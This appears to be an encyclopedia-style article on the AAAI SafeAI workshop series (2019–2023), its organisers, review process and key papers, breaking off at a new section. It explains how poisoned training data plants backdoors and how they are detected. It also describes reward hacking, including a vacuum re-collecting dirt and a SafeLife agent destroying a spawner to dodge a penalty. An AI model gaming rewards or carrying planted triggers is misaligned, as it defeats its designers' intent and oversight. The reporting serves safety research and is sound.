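# SafeAI: the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, 2019–2023

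## What was SafeAI, and how did it work?

SafeAI, the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, was a small annual research meeting held from 2019 to 2023. It brought together engineers whose job is to show that a car, an aircraft or a medical device is safe enough to use, and researchers who study whether an AI system will pursue the goals its makers intended. Both groups call their subject safety, but they have different training and largely different concerns.

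The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a nonprofit scientific society founded in 1979, hosted SafeAI. AAAI holds a large annual conference, where researchers present peer-reviewed papers to the whole field, and runs a set of workshops alongside it. It describes a workshop as an informal setting for exchange on one chosen focus, and tries to keep each one to roughly 25 to 65 participants so that people talk to each other.

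SafeAI was one of many workshops at AAAI. Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2019), in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference*, count 16 workshops in SafeAI's first year. Bang, Barash and colleagues (2020), in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*, count 23 a year later, and Aha, Alderucci and colleagues count 39 in 2022. Some of these overlapped with SafeAI. In 2019, one dealt with dependable and secure machine learning and another with cyber security. SafeAI was unusual in trying to cover topics from certification to the long-term risks of very general systems.

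### Two meanings of safety

Safety engineering is the practice of finding hazards in a system, reducing them, and showing with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, engineers designing a lift ask what happens if the cable snaps or the power fails, fit a brake that grips the rails without power, test the brake, and give an inspector the file that documents all this. Lifts, cars, trains and many medical devices are safety-critical systems, meaning their failure can injure people or cause serious damage.

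Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. Suppose a manufacturer trains a robot vacuum cleaner to collect as much dirt as possible. Even with every part working, the robot can raise its score by tipping out its bag and collecting the same dirt again. This happens because its training rewarded the amount of dirt collected, which was only a stand-in for a clean floor. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking.

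The boundary is not sharp, since a safety engineer would also object to the vacuum cleaner and would probably blame faulty requirements. The two sides differ in how much they can take as given. The lift's engineers can write down beforehand what the lift must do, and they know what sort of building it will stand in. Alignment researchers seldom have to convince an inspector, but they often have in mind a system that learns its own behaviour and works across many tasks, for which nobody can write a complete list of requirements.

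SafeAI's first call for papers, which AAAI printed in its 2019 workshop programme, combined the two vocabularies in one list of 18 topics. The list included safety standards, run-time monitoring and industrial experience, as well as reward hacking and corrigibility (whether people can correct a system or switch it off without it resisting). It also included negative side effects, the harm an agent does to its surroundings because its objective does not mention them.

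The call set out eight guiding questions as well. The organisers kept them for all five editions with hardly a word changed, and Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, call them the main topics of the series. In brief:

- How well do existing methods make AI and machine learning safe, and where are the gaps?
- How can engineers build trustworthy software architectures for AI?
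- How can developers make AI-based systems more ethically aligned?
- What does safe interaction between people and machines require of safety engineering?
- Which considerations and experiences from industry are relevant?
- How can evaluators characterise AI systems by their risks and vulnerabilities?
- How can the field develop solid technical visions and new paradigms for AI safety?
- How do a system's capability and generality, and trade-offs with performance, affect its safety?

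Most of this is closer to the engineers' concerns than to alignment. The questions on ethical alignment and on generality would have been the most familiar to an alignment researcher. The organisers used "general" to mean systems not built for one particular application, which they thought could bring unanticipated risks.

### The organisers

SafeAI's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) lists the workshop's five founders as editors. Among them, Huáscar Espinoza worked at CEA LIST, a technology institute within France's atomic energy commission, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen worked at the Advanced Technology Laboratories of Lockheed Martin, the American aerospace and defence company. They connected the workshop to industry. Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool works on verification, which uses mathematical methods to check what a neural network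 can and cannot do. José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València studies how to measure AI systems' abilities.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came from the University of Cambridge, whose Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) researches threats to humanity's survival. According to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), the centre took part because it wanted such workshops to embed safety in the wider field of AI and provide a venue for good AI safety research.

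Three more organisers joined for the second edition, according to the title page of its proceedings (SafeAI, 2020). They were Xin Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and John McDermid of the University of York, which has long specialised in safety-critical systems. Both the large-scale risk side and the safety engineering side thus gained a well-known institution. York's engineers already knew of the workshop. Gleirscher, a visiting researcher in York's high-integrity systems group, had forwarded the first call to a mailing list for system-safety specialists less than two weeks before the deadline (*CfP*, 2018), and later reviewed for the workshop.

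In 2022 Gabriel Pedroza of CEA LIST took over as lead. Espinoza, who had moved to a European public-private partnership for electronics, was still one of the nine editors of the volume from SafeAI (2022). For the last edition, *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists Andreas Theodorou of Umeå University, previously a reviewer, as an organiser. Espinoza and Ó hÉigeartaigh are no longer listed as organisers, though Espinoza stayed on as a reviewer.

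The 2022 timetable, SafeAI's *Program*, suggests how the organisers divided the subject among themselves. Hernández-Orallo chaired the session on bias, fairness and value alignment. Mallah chaired safe reinforcement learning, which concerns systems that learn by trial and error without doing damage as they learn. McDermid chaired interpretability and accountability, Chen robustness and uncertainty, and Castillo-Effen testing and assessment. This evidence is not conclusive, since chairing a session mostly means keeping time and calling on speakers.

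### Five editions in figures

Two of the five meetings took place online because of the pandemic, including the 2022 meeting, which SafeAI had announced for Vancouver. In the table below, "Papers" means full papers, and "Talks" means contributed talks without a paper, excluding invited talks.

| Year | Date and place | Submissions | Accepted | Proceedings | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
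| 2019 | 27 January, Honolulu | 33 | 12 papers, 10 short poster papers | CEUR-WS vol. 2301 | Barash and colleagues |
| 2020 | 7 February, New York | 45 | 13 papers, 2 talks, 15 posters | CEUR-WS vol. 2560 | Bang and colleagues |
| 2021 | 8 February, online | 44 | 13 papers, 1 talk, 11 posters | CEUR-WS | Espinoza and colleagues |
| 2022 | 28 February and 1 March, online | 53 | 18 papers, 3 talks, 12 posters | CEUR-WS vol. 3087 | Aha and colleagues |
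| 2023 | 13–14 February, Washington DC | 48 | 17 papers, 11 posters | CEUR-WS | Pedroza and colleagues |

Over the five years, SafeAI received 223 submissions and accepted 73 as full papers, or about 33%. Including talks and posters, the organisers accepted 138 contributions, or 62%. The workshop grew from one day in 2019 to a day and a half in 2022 and two days in 2023.

Two of the published numbers have minor discrepancies. Barash and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 39% for 2019, but 12 papers out of 33 is 36%. The 2022 timetable lists 16 full papers, two fewer than the organisers reported accepting.

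### From submission to proceedings

Authors could submit a full technical paper of six to eight pages, a shorter position paper, or a one-page proposal for a talk without a paper. In 2020, SafeAI added a category for position papers on the AI Safety Landscape. This was a mapping project that the organisers had begun at AISafety, the sister workshop at the IJCAI conference.

At least two members of the programme committee read each submission. Reviewing was single-blind, so reviewers knew who the authors were but authors did not know who had reviewed them. Another workshop in the 2019 AAAI programme, on the analysis of emotion, required anonymous papers and double-blind review. SafeAI let authors submit anonymously if they preferred, which had some value in a small field where committee members also submitted work. The 2021 programme, for example, has a paper by Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence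 Science and Technology Laboratory, who sat on the committee, and a poster by two of the organisers.

The committee was as mixed as the organising team. In 2021 it had 55 members, including the organisers. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, both known for work on alignment, served alongside people from Renault, NVIDIA, Intel and the safety consultancy Adelard. Each of the 44 submissions got two reviews, so members averaged fewer than two reviews each. They had to review quickly, because the 2020 edition allowed only 18 days between the submission deadline on 20 November and the notification of authors on 8 December, and the 2022 edition allowed 17.

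In 2020, SafeAI welcomed papers that AAAI's main conference had rejected and invited authors to include the conference's reviews as additional material. This was sensible because a paper on safety arguments for a machine-learning component, for example, may be rejected by a general AI conference for containing no new algorithm, while a committee that includes safety engineers would judge it differently. The same policy can also fill a workshop with weaker work, and the acceptance figures alone don't show which happened more often.

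Accepted papers went into CEUR-WS, a free online series of workshop proceedings. The series is archival in the sense that nobody can withdraw a paper after publication. Authors kept their copyright and released the text under a Creative Commons licence that lets others reuse it with attribution. They could also present their work without publishing it there, which helped anyone who hoped to submit the same paper later to a journal or conference that refuses previously published work. The proceedings came out a week before the workshop in 2019 and just under three weeks after it in 2020.

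### The debates and the prize

The organisers deliberately kept talks short. Presenters had ten minutes for a full paper, compared with twenty at the 2019 workshop on dependable machine learning. In the 2021 call, the organisers explained that a talk can do little more than get people interested in reading the paper, since only the paper lasts. They added that a longer, more detailed talk might lose listeners from other disciplines.

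Sessions used the time saved for critical discussion. Each had a discussant, usually a committee member or a presenter from another session, who critically reviewed the papers. The presenters then joined a panel to debate the individual papers and their common issues, while the session chair took questions from the audience. Posters got a two-minute pitch, and in 2023 the poster papers had their own sessions, with five minutes per paper.

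The time available for debate varied by session. In 2022 the session on safe reinforcement learning had 70 minutes for four papers. At ten minutes a paper, that left half an hour for three discussants and everyone else. The session on interpretability and accountability had 25 minutes for two papers, so its debate is unlikely to have lasted more than five minutes. The choice of discussants brought different fields into contact. Roel Dobbe of TU Delft, who gave an invited talk that year on AI from a system safety perspective, was a discussant in the session that included a paper on legal culpability for an agent's side effects. Ben Bucknall of Uppsala University, who had a poster on near-term AI as a factor in existential risk, discussed the papers on reinforcement learning.

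The organisers knew that this arrangement could go badly. In *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, their opening slides for the second edition, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) warned that one could probably criticise any of the day's papers harshly, because with so many perspectives in the room every author was likely to have missed something important. They still asked participants to be critical, but constructively, and said the community had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be of any use.

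Participants also chose the best paper. According to SafeAI, the programme committee named five candidates in 2020, and everyone at the workshop could vote in an online poll. Two papers shared the award that year. Specialists controlled quality through the shortlist, but a mixed audience made the final choice, and many of them worked outside the winner's speciality. A vote like this probably favours papers that people from both fields can follow.

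### Why submit to a workshop?

SafeAI suited work that a conference track has little room for, such as a four-page argument, an early experiment, or an engineer's account of what went wrong when a company tried to certify a learned component. It also promised authors a critic who had read their paper, quite possibly one from the other field. The main conference was better for an author who had a finished result and wanted prestige.

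SafeAI papers were similar in some ways to preprints, which are papers posted online by their authors without peer review. SafeAI told authors that CEUR-WS was "similar to arxiv", the largest preprint server in the field, because both make the text free to read and let authors keep their rights. The workshop added at least two reviews, a place in an edited volume and an audience for a day. For alignment researchers in 2019, the volume may have mattered most, since CSER named a publication venue among its aims. Safety engineers already had their own conferences and standards committees, but at SafeAI they could present their work to people who build and study learning systems.

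## What did its safety-engineering papers show?

Many of SafeAI's engineering papers concern learned components, the parts of a larger system that get their behaviour from training examples instead of rules written by a programmer. One example is the software that recognises objects in a car's camera image. Engineers normally check software against a specification, but nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. The papers below, from the first two editions, deal with sabotaged training examples, mistakes that a component makes with high confidence, and the safety case, which is the argument a developer has to present to an inspector that the system is safe.

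### Finding poisoned training data

A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a model. The model works normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), which won SafeAI's best-paper award in 2019, describes an earlier attack on a road-sign classifier. The attackers added training images of stop signs with a special sticker, labelled as speed limits. The trained network recognised ordinary stop signs but classified any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. Ordinary tests miss such a fault because the test images don't contain the sticker.

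Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can tamper with some of the training examples and their labels, but not with the training itself. That is a realistic threat for a company that buys or crowdsources its data. Unlike several earlier defences, their new method, Activation Clustering, doesn't need a large set of examples known to be clean, or any at all, which matters because such a company may not have them.

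A neural network passes each input through layers of simple units, and the number that a unit puts out is its activation. A stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign get the same answer from the poisoned network, but for different reasons, and the difference shows in the activations. The method works as follows:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last layer before the output.
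3. Sort these records by class and compress each one to ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two groups with k-means, a standard procedure that puts each record with the nearer of two group centres.
5. Test whether either group is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two groups, even from clean data. The most reliable test was to train a second network without the suspect group and then have it classify that group. The second network mostly gives clean examples the label they already have and assigns poisoned ones to the class they came from. In one poisoned group of handwritten digits, it gave 1% their existing label and 90% their true class.

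| Data | Trigger | Share poisoned | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Inverted pixels in a corner | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| LISA, road signs | Image of a sticky note | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews | A signature after the review | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. It matters here because a detector that labels every example clean would be 90% accurate on data with 10% poison, yet would find none of the poisoned ones. When the team clustered the raw digit images instead of the activations, accuracy fell to 58.6% and the F1 score to 15.8%.

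The method also worked when the team merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, which it might have split by digit instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones. Chen and colleagues then repaired the network by giving the poisoned digits their true labels and continuing training for 14 passes, compared with 80 for training from scratch. Error rates fell from between 31% and 35% to 1.6% or less.

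These scores are excellent, but they come from small datasets with fairly conspicuous triggers. A quicker version of the final test, which uses the silhouette score to measure how cleanly two groups separate, performed poorly even in the original experiments. For the warning-sign class, the score was 0.09 both with and without poison.

Later work found more serious failures. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clean and poisoned examples no longer separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the silhouette score on backdoors that exist without any deliberate poisoning, a harder setting than Chen and colleagues had designed for. Clean and backdoored sets got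 overlapping scores, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the backdoored ones.

By 2026 much of the work had moved to large language models, where the defender may have no training data to examine. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes two such cases, one where the attacker has deleted the poisoned data and one where an auditor is inspecting a published model that came without it. Activation Clustering needs that data, so it can't be used in either case. *ToxScreen* instead compares four ways of eliciting the hidden behaviour from the finished model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) still cites the SafeAI paper, alongside newer methods that search a model's weights.

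### When a confident answer is wrong

A network trained on clean data still makes mistakes. Engineers can tolerate some of them if the system detects them in time, so they often add a monitor that switches from the learned component to a simpler, verified fallback when something looks wrong. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, one of the two best papers of 2020, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues studied a monitor that relies on the network's own confidence. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a fixed object but has low confidence, the car can switch to the fallback and avoid a collision, whereas the same mistake made with high confidence doesn't trigger the fallback.

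Accuracy alone does not show this difference, so the team, from the Fraunhofer research institute IKS in Munich, used two other measures. The Remaining Error Rate is the share of all predictions that are confident but wrong, and should be as low as possible. The Remaining Accuracy Rate is the share that are confident and right. It should be high, because a system that is never confident would stay in fallback mode and do no useful work.

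Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions and the system trusts those with a confidence above 0.8:

| | Trusted | Sent to fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The Remaining Error Rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%, and the Remaining Accuracy Rate is 84%. If the engineers raise the threshold so that only 700 right and 5 wrong predictions pass, the rates become 0.5% and 70%, and the fallback has to handle 295 cases instead of 140. Accuracy is 90% at both thresholds. Another classifier with 95% accuracy could still be more dangerous, because if it were confident in 40 of its 50 mistakes, its Remaining Error Rate would be 4%.

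Henne and colleagues compared five sources of confidence on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German set of 43 kinds of traffic sign:

- Softmax, the baseline, reads the network's ordinary output scores as probabilities. They are often too high.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, each time with random units switched off, and averages the results.
- Deep Ensembles average several separately trained networks.
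- Learned Confidence adds a second output, trained to estimate whether the first is right.
- Evidential Deep Learning estimates how much evidence there is for each class.

Learned Confidence trains a network to output a confidence c between 0 and 1 along with a probability p for the right answer. The training procedure replaces p with cp + (1 − c), which acts as a hint, and adds a penalty of −λ log c to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's weight. With p = 0.4 and c = 0.5, the hint raises the probability to 0.7 and cuts the ordinary training loss from 0.92 to 0.36. With p = 0.95 and the same c, the penalty is the same, but the ordinary loss falls by only about 0.03. Training therefore pushes confidence down on inputs that the network gets wrong and up on those it gets right.

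Deep Ensembles gave the best balance of the two rates on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the hardest, reducing the Remaining Error Rate from almost 12% to 2% meant accepting a Remaining Accuracy Rate of 75%. Learned Confidence was a strong second there. It also needs only one run per image, while the ensemble used seven and Monte Carlo dropout used 100, which is an important advantage on a car's computer. Softmax did surprisingly well on traffic signs, probably because the network was small, but its confidence was much less useful in a deeper network.

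The ranking has a weakness because the main comparison used the deeper network for Learned Confidence, which worked better there, and the small network for the other methods. Evidential Deep Learning performed so poorly on traffic signs that the study omitted it from those results. The study also left inputs unlike anything in the training data to future work, although a car will certainly encounter some.

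*Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schon, 2020) also found ensembles consistently more reliable than dropout in tests meant to reflect real-world conditions. More recent work ties uncertainty to the safety argument for a whole system. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses evidence about an automated parking system's model and surroundings to calculate how much confidence to place in that argument.

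The other best paper of 2020, PURSS by Salay and colleagues, extended Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance, to account for uncertainty about what a car perceives. In slides on the approach, co-author Czarnecki connects misclassifications and measurement errors to the safety requirements that perception must meet. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (2022), Bernhard, Hart and colleagues added to the same rules an explicit limit on the probability that the car's safety margin is too small.

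### Building an assurance case

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a 2020 SafeAI paper by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, offers reusable templates for assurance cases and a development process that produces the evidence for them. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a self-driving car, a low error rate would not persuade an inspector by itself. The inspector would also want to know who chose the test images and whether they resemble the roads where the car will drive.

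Their central template claims that a model meets its safety requirements in a defined operating environment. It marks six places where a reader could fairly ask for more: the environment, the requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the test results. Each needs a supporting argument of its own. A small case for a car's pedestrian classifier, assembled from examples in the paper, could look like this:

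| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim about the car | The classifier adds no unacceptable risk |
| Claim about the classifier | It meets its safety requirements on the roads where the car will drive |
| One requirement | With a scratch of up to 1 mm on the lens, at least 98% of classifications are right |
| Evidence that it is met | Tests on images taken through lenses scratched in a laboratory |
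| Support for the data | An analysis finds enough pedestrians pushing bicycles, who had caused earlier failures |
| Support for the model | Training penalised mistaking an adult for a tree more than mistaking an adult for a child |
| Support for the tests | A separate team collected difficult images and kept them from the developers |

The layout helps an inspector see which claims to question. For instance, to be 95% confident that accuracy is at least 98%, the testers would need 149 correct answers in a row, and even then the images would have to be independent and represent real driving. The 1 mm figure also needs a justification, which should come from an analysis of the car's hazards.

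Writing such requirements is hard, as one of the paper's examples shows. Under that requirement, a small change to any input should never change the result. No useful classifier can satisfy this, because as a picture of a pedestrian gradually changes into a picture of a tree, the answer must switch at some point. Picardi and colleagues call deriving requirements an open challenge, and they leave much of deployment to later research. The paper has no experiment, and evaluation with partners in healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry was still going on.

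### From the workshop paper to AMLAS

A year later, the University of York turned this line of work into full guidance called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. York released it on 4 February 2021, according to the university's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites the SafeAI paper in its opening paragraph, and its six authors include all five who wrote that paper.

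AMLAS also kept much of the workshop paper's content. Both documents require relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data and a set of test data hidden from the developers, and both call for a log of development decisions. AMLAS adds an opening stage that sets the scope of the argument, and it develops the deployment stage that the workshop paper had only sketched.

The SafeAI paper was one step towards AMLAS, but probably not the decisive one. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues say in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), York's journal account of the method, that AMLAS started from a survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. They do not cite the 2020 workshop paper, which had taken its lists of desirable qualities for data and models from the same survey.

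AMLAS is used well beyond York. Paterson and colleagues report that it has been applied to a satellite that detects wildfires, an emergency brake for cars and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, and that it has supported guidance in Britain's health service and defence laboratory. Craft Prospect, the space company behind the wildfire project, first tried the method on a simulated mission and then used it in other work, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. In April 2026, Murali's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* presented work done at Thales UK that aligns the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS.

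One medical application shows why the safety argument has to continue after release. When developers deployed a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, they found a hazard that the design analysis had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This led them to re-examine the original hazard analysis, which is done before AMLAS and provides the safety requirements for its first stage.

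Critics consider the method weak in this later period. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticizes AMLAS for concentrating on development, relying on manual work and having few supporting tools. York offers a prototype tool from May 2022. Its 2025 account describes monitoring during operation, but Paterson and colleagues still list monitoring among the open questions. They are also still evaluating how well the method works in practice. The published applications show that teams can follow the method, but not that their systems cause fewer accidents.

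AMLAS also covers only part of current AI, mainly models trained on labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues leave out large language models. Other researchers are extending the approach. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops argument templates for cars driven by models that combine vision, language and action.

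## What did its alignment papers show?

Picardi and colleagues described writing safety requirements for a single learned component as an open challenge. SafeAI's alignment papers deal with the same difficulty in specifying the goal of a whole system. They examine whether anyone can define what is good for a population, how to stop a system from damaging things its objective leaves out, when a system has an incentive to manipulate people, and whether a debate between two AI systems helps a person find the truth. Their evidence is mostly proofs and experiments in small simulated worlds.

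### Ethical principles that cannot all hold

Many AI systems pursue a goal through a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, an invited paper for the first SafeAI, Eckersley (2019) argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use utility functions. Examples of such systems include autonomous weapons and software that divides money and doctors' time among patients.

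The argument comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems showing that plausible principles conflict. The simplest one that Eckersley presents has four:

- **Quality:** some population of very happy, equally well-off people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
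- **Dominance Addition:** making everyone happier and adding more people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
- **Inequality Aversion:** if a few people are well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to be equal, even at a level only a little above the worst.
- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and happier than anyone in the second, the first is better.

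Some invented numbers show the conflict. Any welfare above zero means a life worth living.

| World | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| B | 1,000 people at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | 200,000 | 2 |
| C | 100,000 people at 2 | 200,000 | 2 |
| D | 100,000 people at 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

By Dominance Addition, B is at least as good as A. By Inequality Aversion, C is at least as good as B, assuming that 99,000 badly-off people are enough. By Egalitarian Dominance, D is better than C, so D must be better than A. But if A is the excellent population that Quality requires, and a life at welfare 3 is barely worth living, then A is at least as good as D.

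No utility function can satisfy all four principles, because together they rank the outcomes in a cycle, and a function's values can't keep increasing around a cycle. A function that adds up welfare ranks D first, which violates Quality, while one that averages welfare ranks B far below A, which violates Dominance Addition. Eckersley argues that learning the function from human feedback doesn't help, because the learned function still ranks every outcome and people's choices between pairs of outcomes contain the same conflict.

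Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain, in one of two ways. In the first, the system may answer that two outcomes cannot be compared. At least two comparisons in the circle must then stay open, because if only one did, the others would settle it. In the second, the system gives each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking of the four worlds breaks at least one principle, so the four principles' probabilities of being broken sum to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25% or more. For a circle of n steps, at least one is 1/n or more.

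A system with uncertain goals can act when one option is clearly more likely to be best and ask a person otherwise. Eckersley also conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents with certain, open-ended goals would almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain goals would tolerate others unless they threatened a wide range of objectives.

The main objection, which Eckersley calls the largest difficulty, is that an uncertain system still has to act. Eckersley considers several options, including doing nothing, asking for supervision and choosing at random, but finds none ideal. If the system considers each of the four principles 75% likely to hold, is offered one swap at a time, and always takes the option more likely to be better, it will go from A to B to C to D and back to A. Making the objective uncertain therefore leaves part of the problem to be solved in the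 decision rule.

Philosophers can also avoid the conflict by giving up a principle, and some reject Quality. Eckersley replies that building one answer into a machine would be irresponsible while people disagree so much. Such disagreement is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that every answer is wrong.

### Measuring side effects in SafeLife

A year later Eckersley co-wrote a more practical paper, on negative side effects. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had made these a standard research topic in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They pointed out that the world is fairly well arranged for people, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. This suggests penalising an agent for changing things, so that its designers don't have to list everything it should leave alone.

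*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a set of game levels for testing such ideas. The levels are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only with two or three live neighbours. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid, creating and removing live cells. The agent earns three points for each new cell on a blue target and one for each unwanted red cell it removes.

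Many levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect the agent's reward. They are often fragile, so one careless step can destroy a whole pattern. Some levels have spawners that keep producing yellow cells at random.

SafeLife scores the damage as follows:

1. Let the agent finish, then run the grid for another 1,000 steps and record how often each square is green.
2. Run the original grid for the same total time without the agent, and record the same for its last 1,000 steps.
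3. Calculate the least work needed to turn one of these two maps into the other.

Moving a green cell by one square adds about 0.2 to the total, moving it by five squares adds 0.76, and losing it adds 1. Dividing the total by the number of green cells in the run without the agent gives 0 for no damage and 1 for the loss of every cell. For example, losing four green cells out of seven gives 0.57. The long simulations are necessary because some patterns change by themselves, so a difference at one moment may mean little.

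Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents only to score points. On levels where the agents had to create patterns, they got 48% of the available points, with a damage score of 0.35. On levels where they had to remove patterns, they got 76%, with a damage score of 0.27.

In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, from the 2021 workshop, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether more training makes agents safer. They trained two common kinds of learning agent, DQN and PPO, and compared them with an agent that acts at random. Each agent played 13,000 games at 13 levels of difficulty.

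| Agent | Training steps | Levels passed | Average reward | Damage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN | 10 million | 9.8% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Random | none | 9.7% | 0.18 | 0.69 |

DQN's reward nearly doubled with training, but its damage score did not fall. PPO became safer between 5 and 10 million steps and then stopped improving. DQN after 5 million steps had the lowest damage score of any agent, but it passed fewer levels than the random agent.

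The averages don't show how damage varied with reward across PPO's games. It was low when the agent earned almost nothing, highest at middling rewards, and low again when the agent earned nearly everything. Burden and colleagues suggest that agents do the most harm when they only partly know what to do, and that a measure of their confidence could give a warning. *How Sure to Be Safe?* (2022) tested this idea in SafeLife and a simpler vase world. A safety policy took over whenever the agent's confidence fell below a threshold, which improved the trade-off between performance and damage. Henne and colleagues had proposed a similar fallback for cars.

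### Why penalties depend on the baseline

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examined the penalties themselves. Most proposals have the same form:

reward = specified reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The designer can make a mistake in choosing the baseline (the state they treat as normal), the measure d of how far the world has moved from it, or the penalty strength λ.

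SafeLife shows how a penalty meant to protect an agent's surroundings can, with a bad baseline, reward the agent for destroying part of them. Wainwright and Eckersley tried a penalty that compared the grid with its starting state and subtracted λ points for every changed square, apart from the agent's targets and its own position. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a spawner produces ten yellow cells. The agent loses 5 points without having done anything. It can recover them by clearing the cells, which is worth as much as removing five red ones. If it destroys the spawner, it loses only 0.5 points, because only one square changes, and it prevents all further losses.

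The trained agents did much the same. On removal levels with spawners, adding the penalty with λ at 0.5 raised their damage to yellow patterns from 0.09, about what chance variation alone produces, to 0.91. The average game length rose from 131 steps to 988. Damage to the green patterns fell only from 0.28 to 0.23.

Other baselines avoid this mistake but cause different ones:

| Baseline | Example of what goes wrong |
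|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent destroys a spawner to stop natural growth |
| The present, if the agent had never acted | A robot earns its reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks as it would have |
| The present, if the agent had skipped its last action | A robot that leaves the front door open has no reason to close it before the wind knocks over a vase |

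Doing nothing can also be unsafe. A driverless car that compares its actions with letting go of the wheel is comparing them with a crash.

How change is measured also matters. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't solve this, because the system shuts the plant down if λ is high and allows the toxic waste if λ is low.

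Attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals, has done well in SafeLife. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested it on four SafeLife tasks and found that preserving the agent's ability to achieve a single, randomly generated goal was enough to reduce side effects. This is encouraging because nobody had to tell the agent about the green patterns, but it leaves open which changes people would welcome.

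Lindner and colleagues think a better baseline must separate the consequences of the task, such as an unbroken vase, from changes made along the way, such as an open door. They suggest causal diagrams could help make this distinction.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

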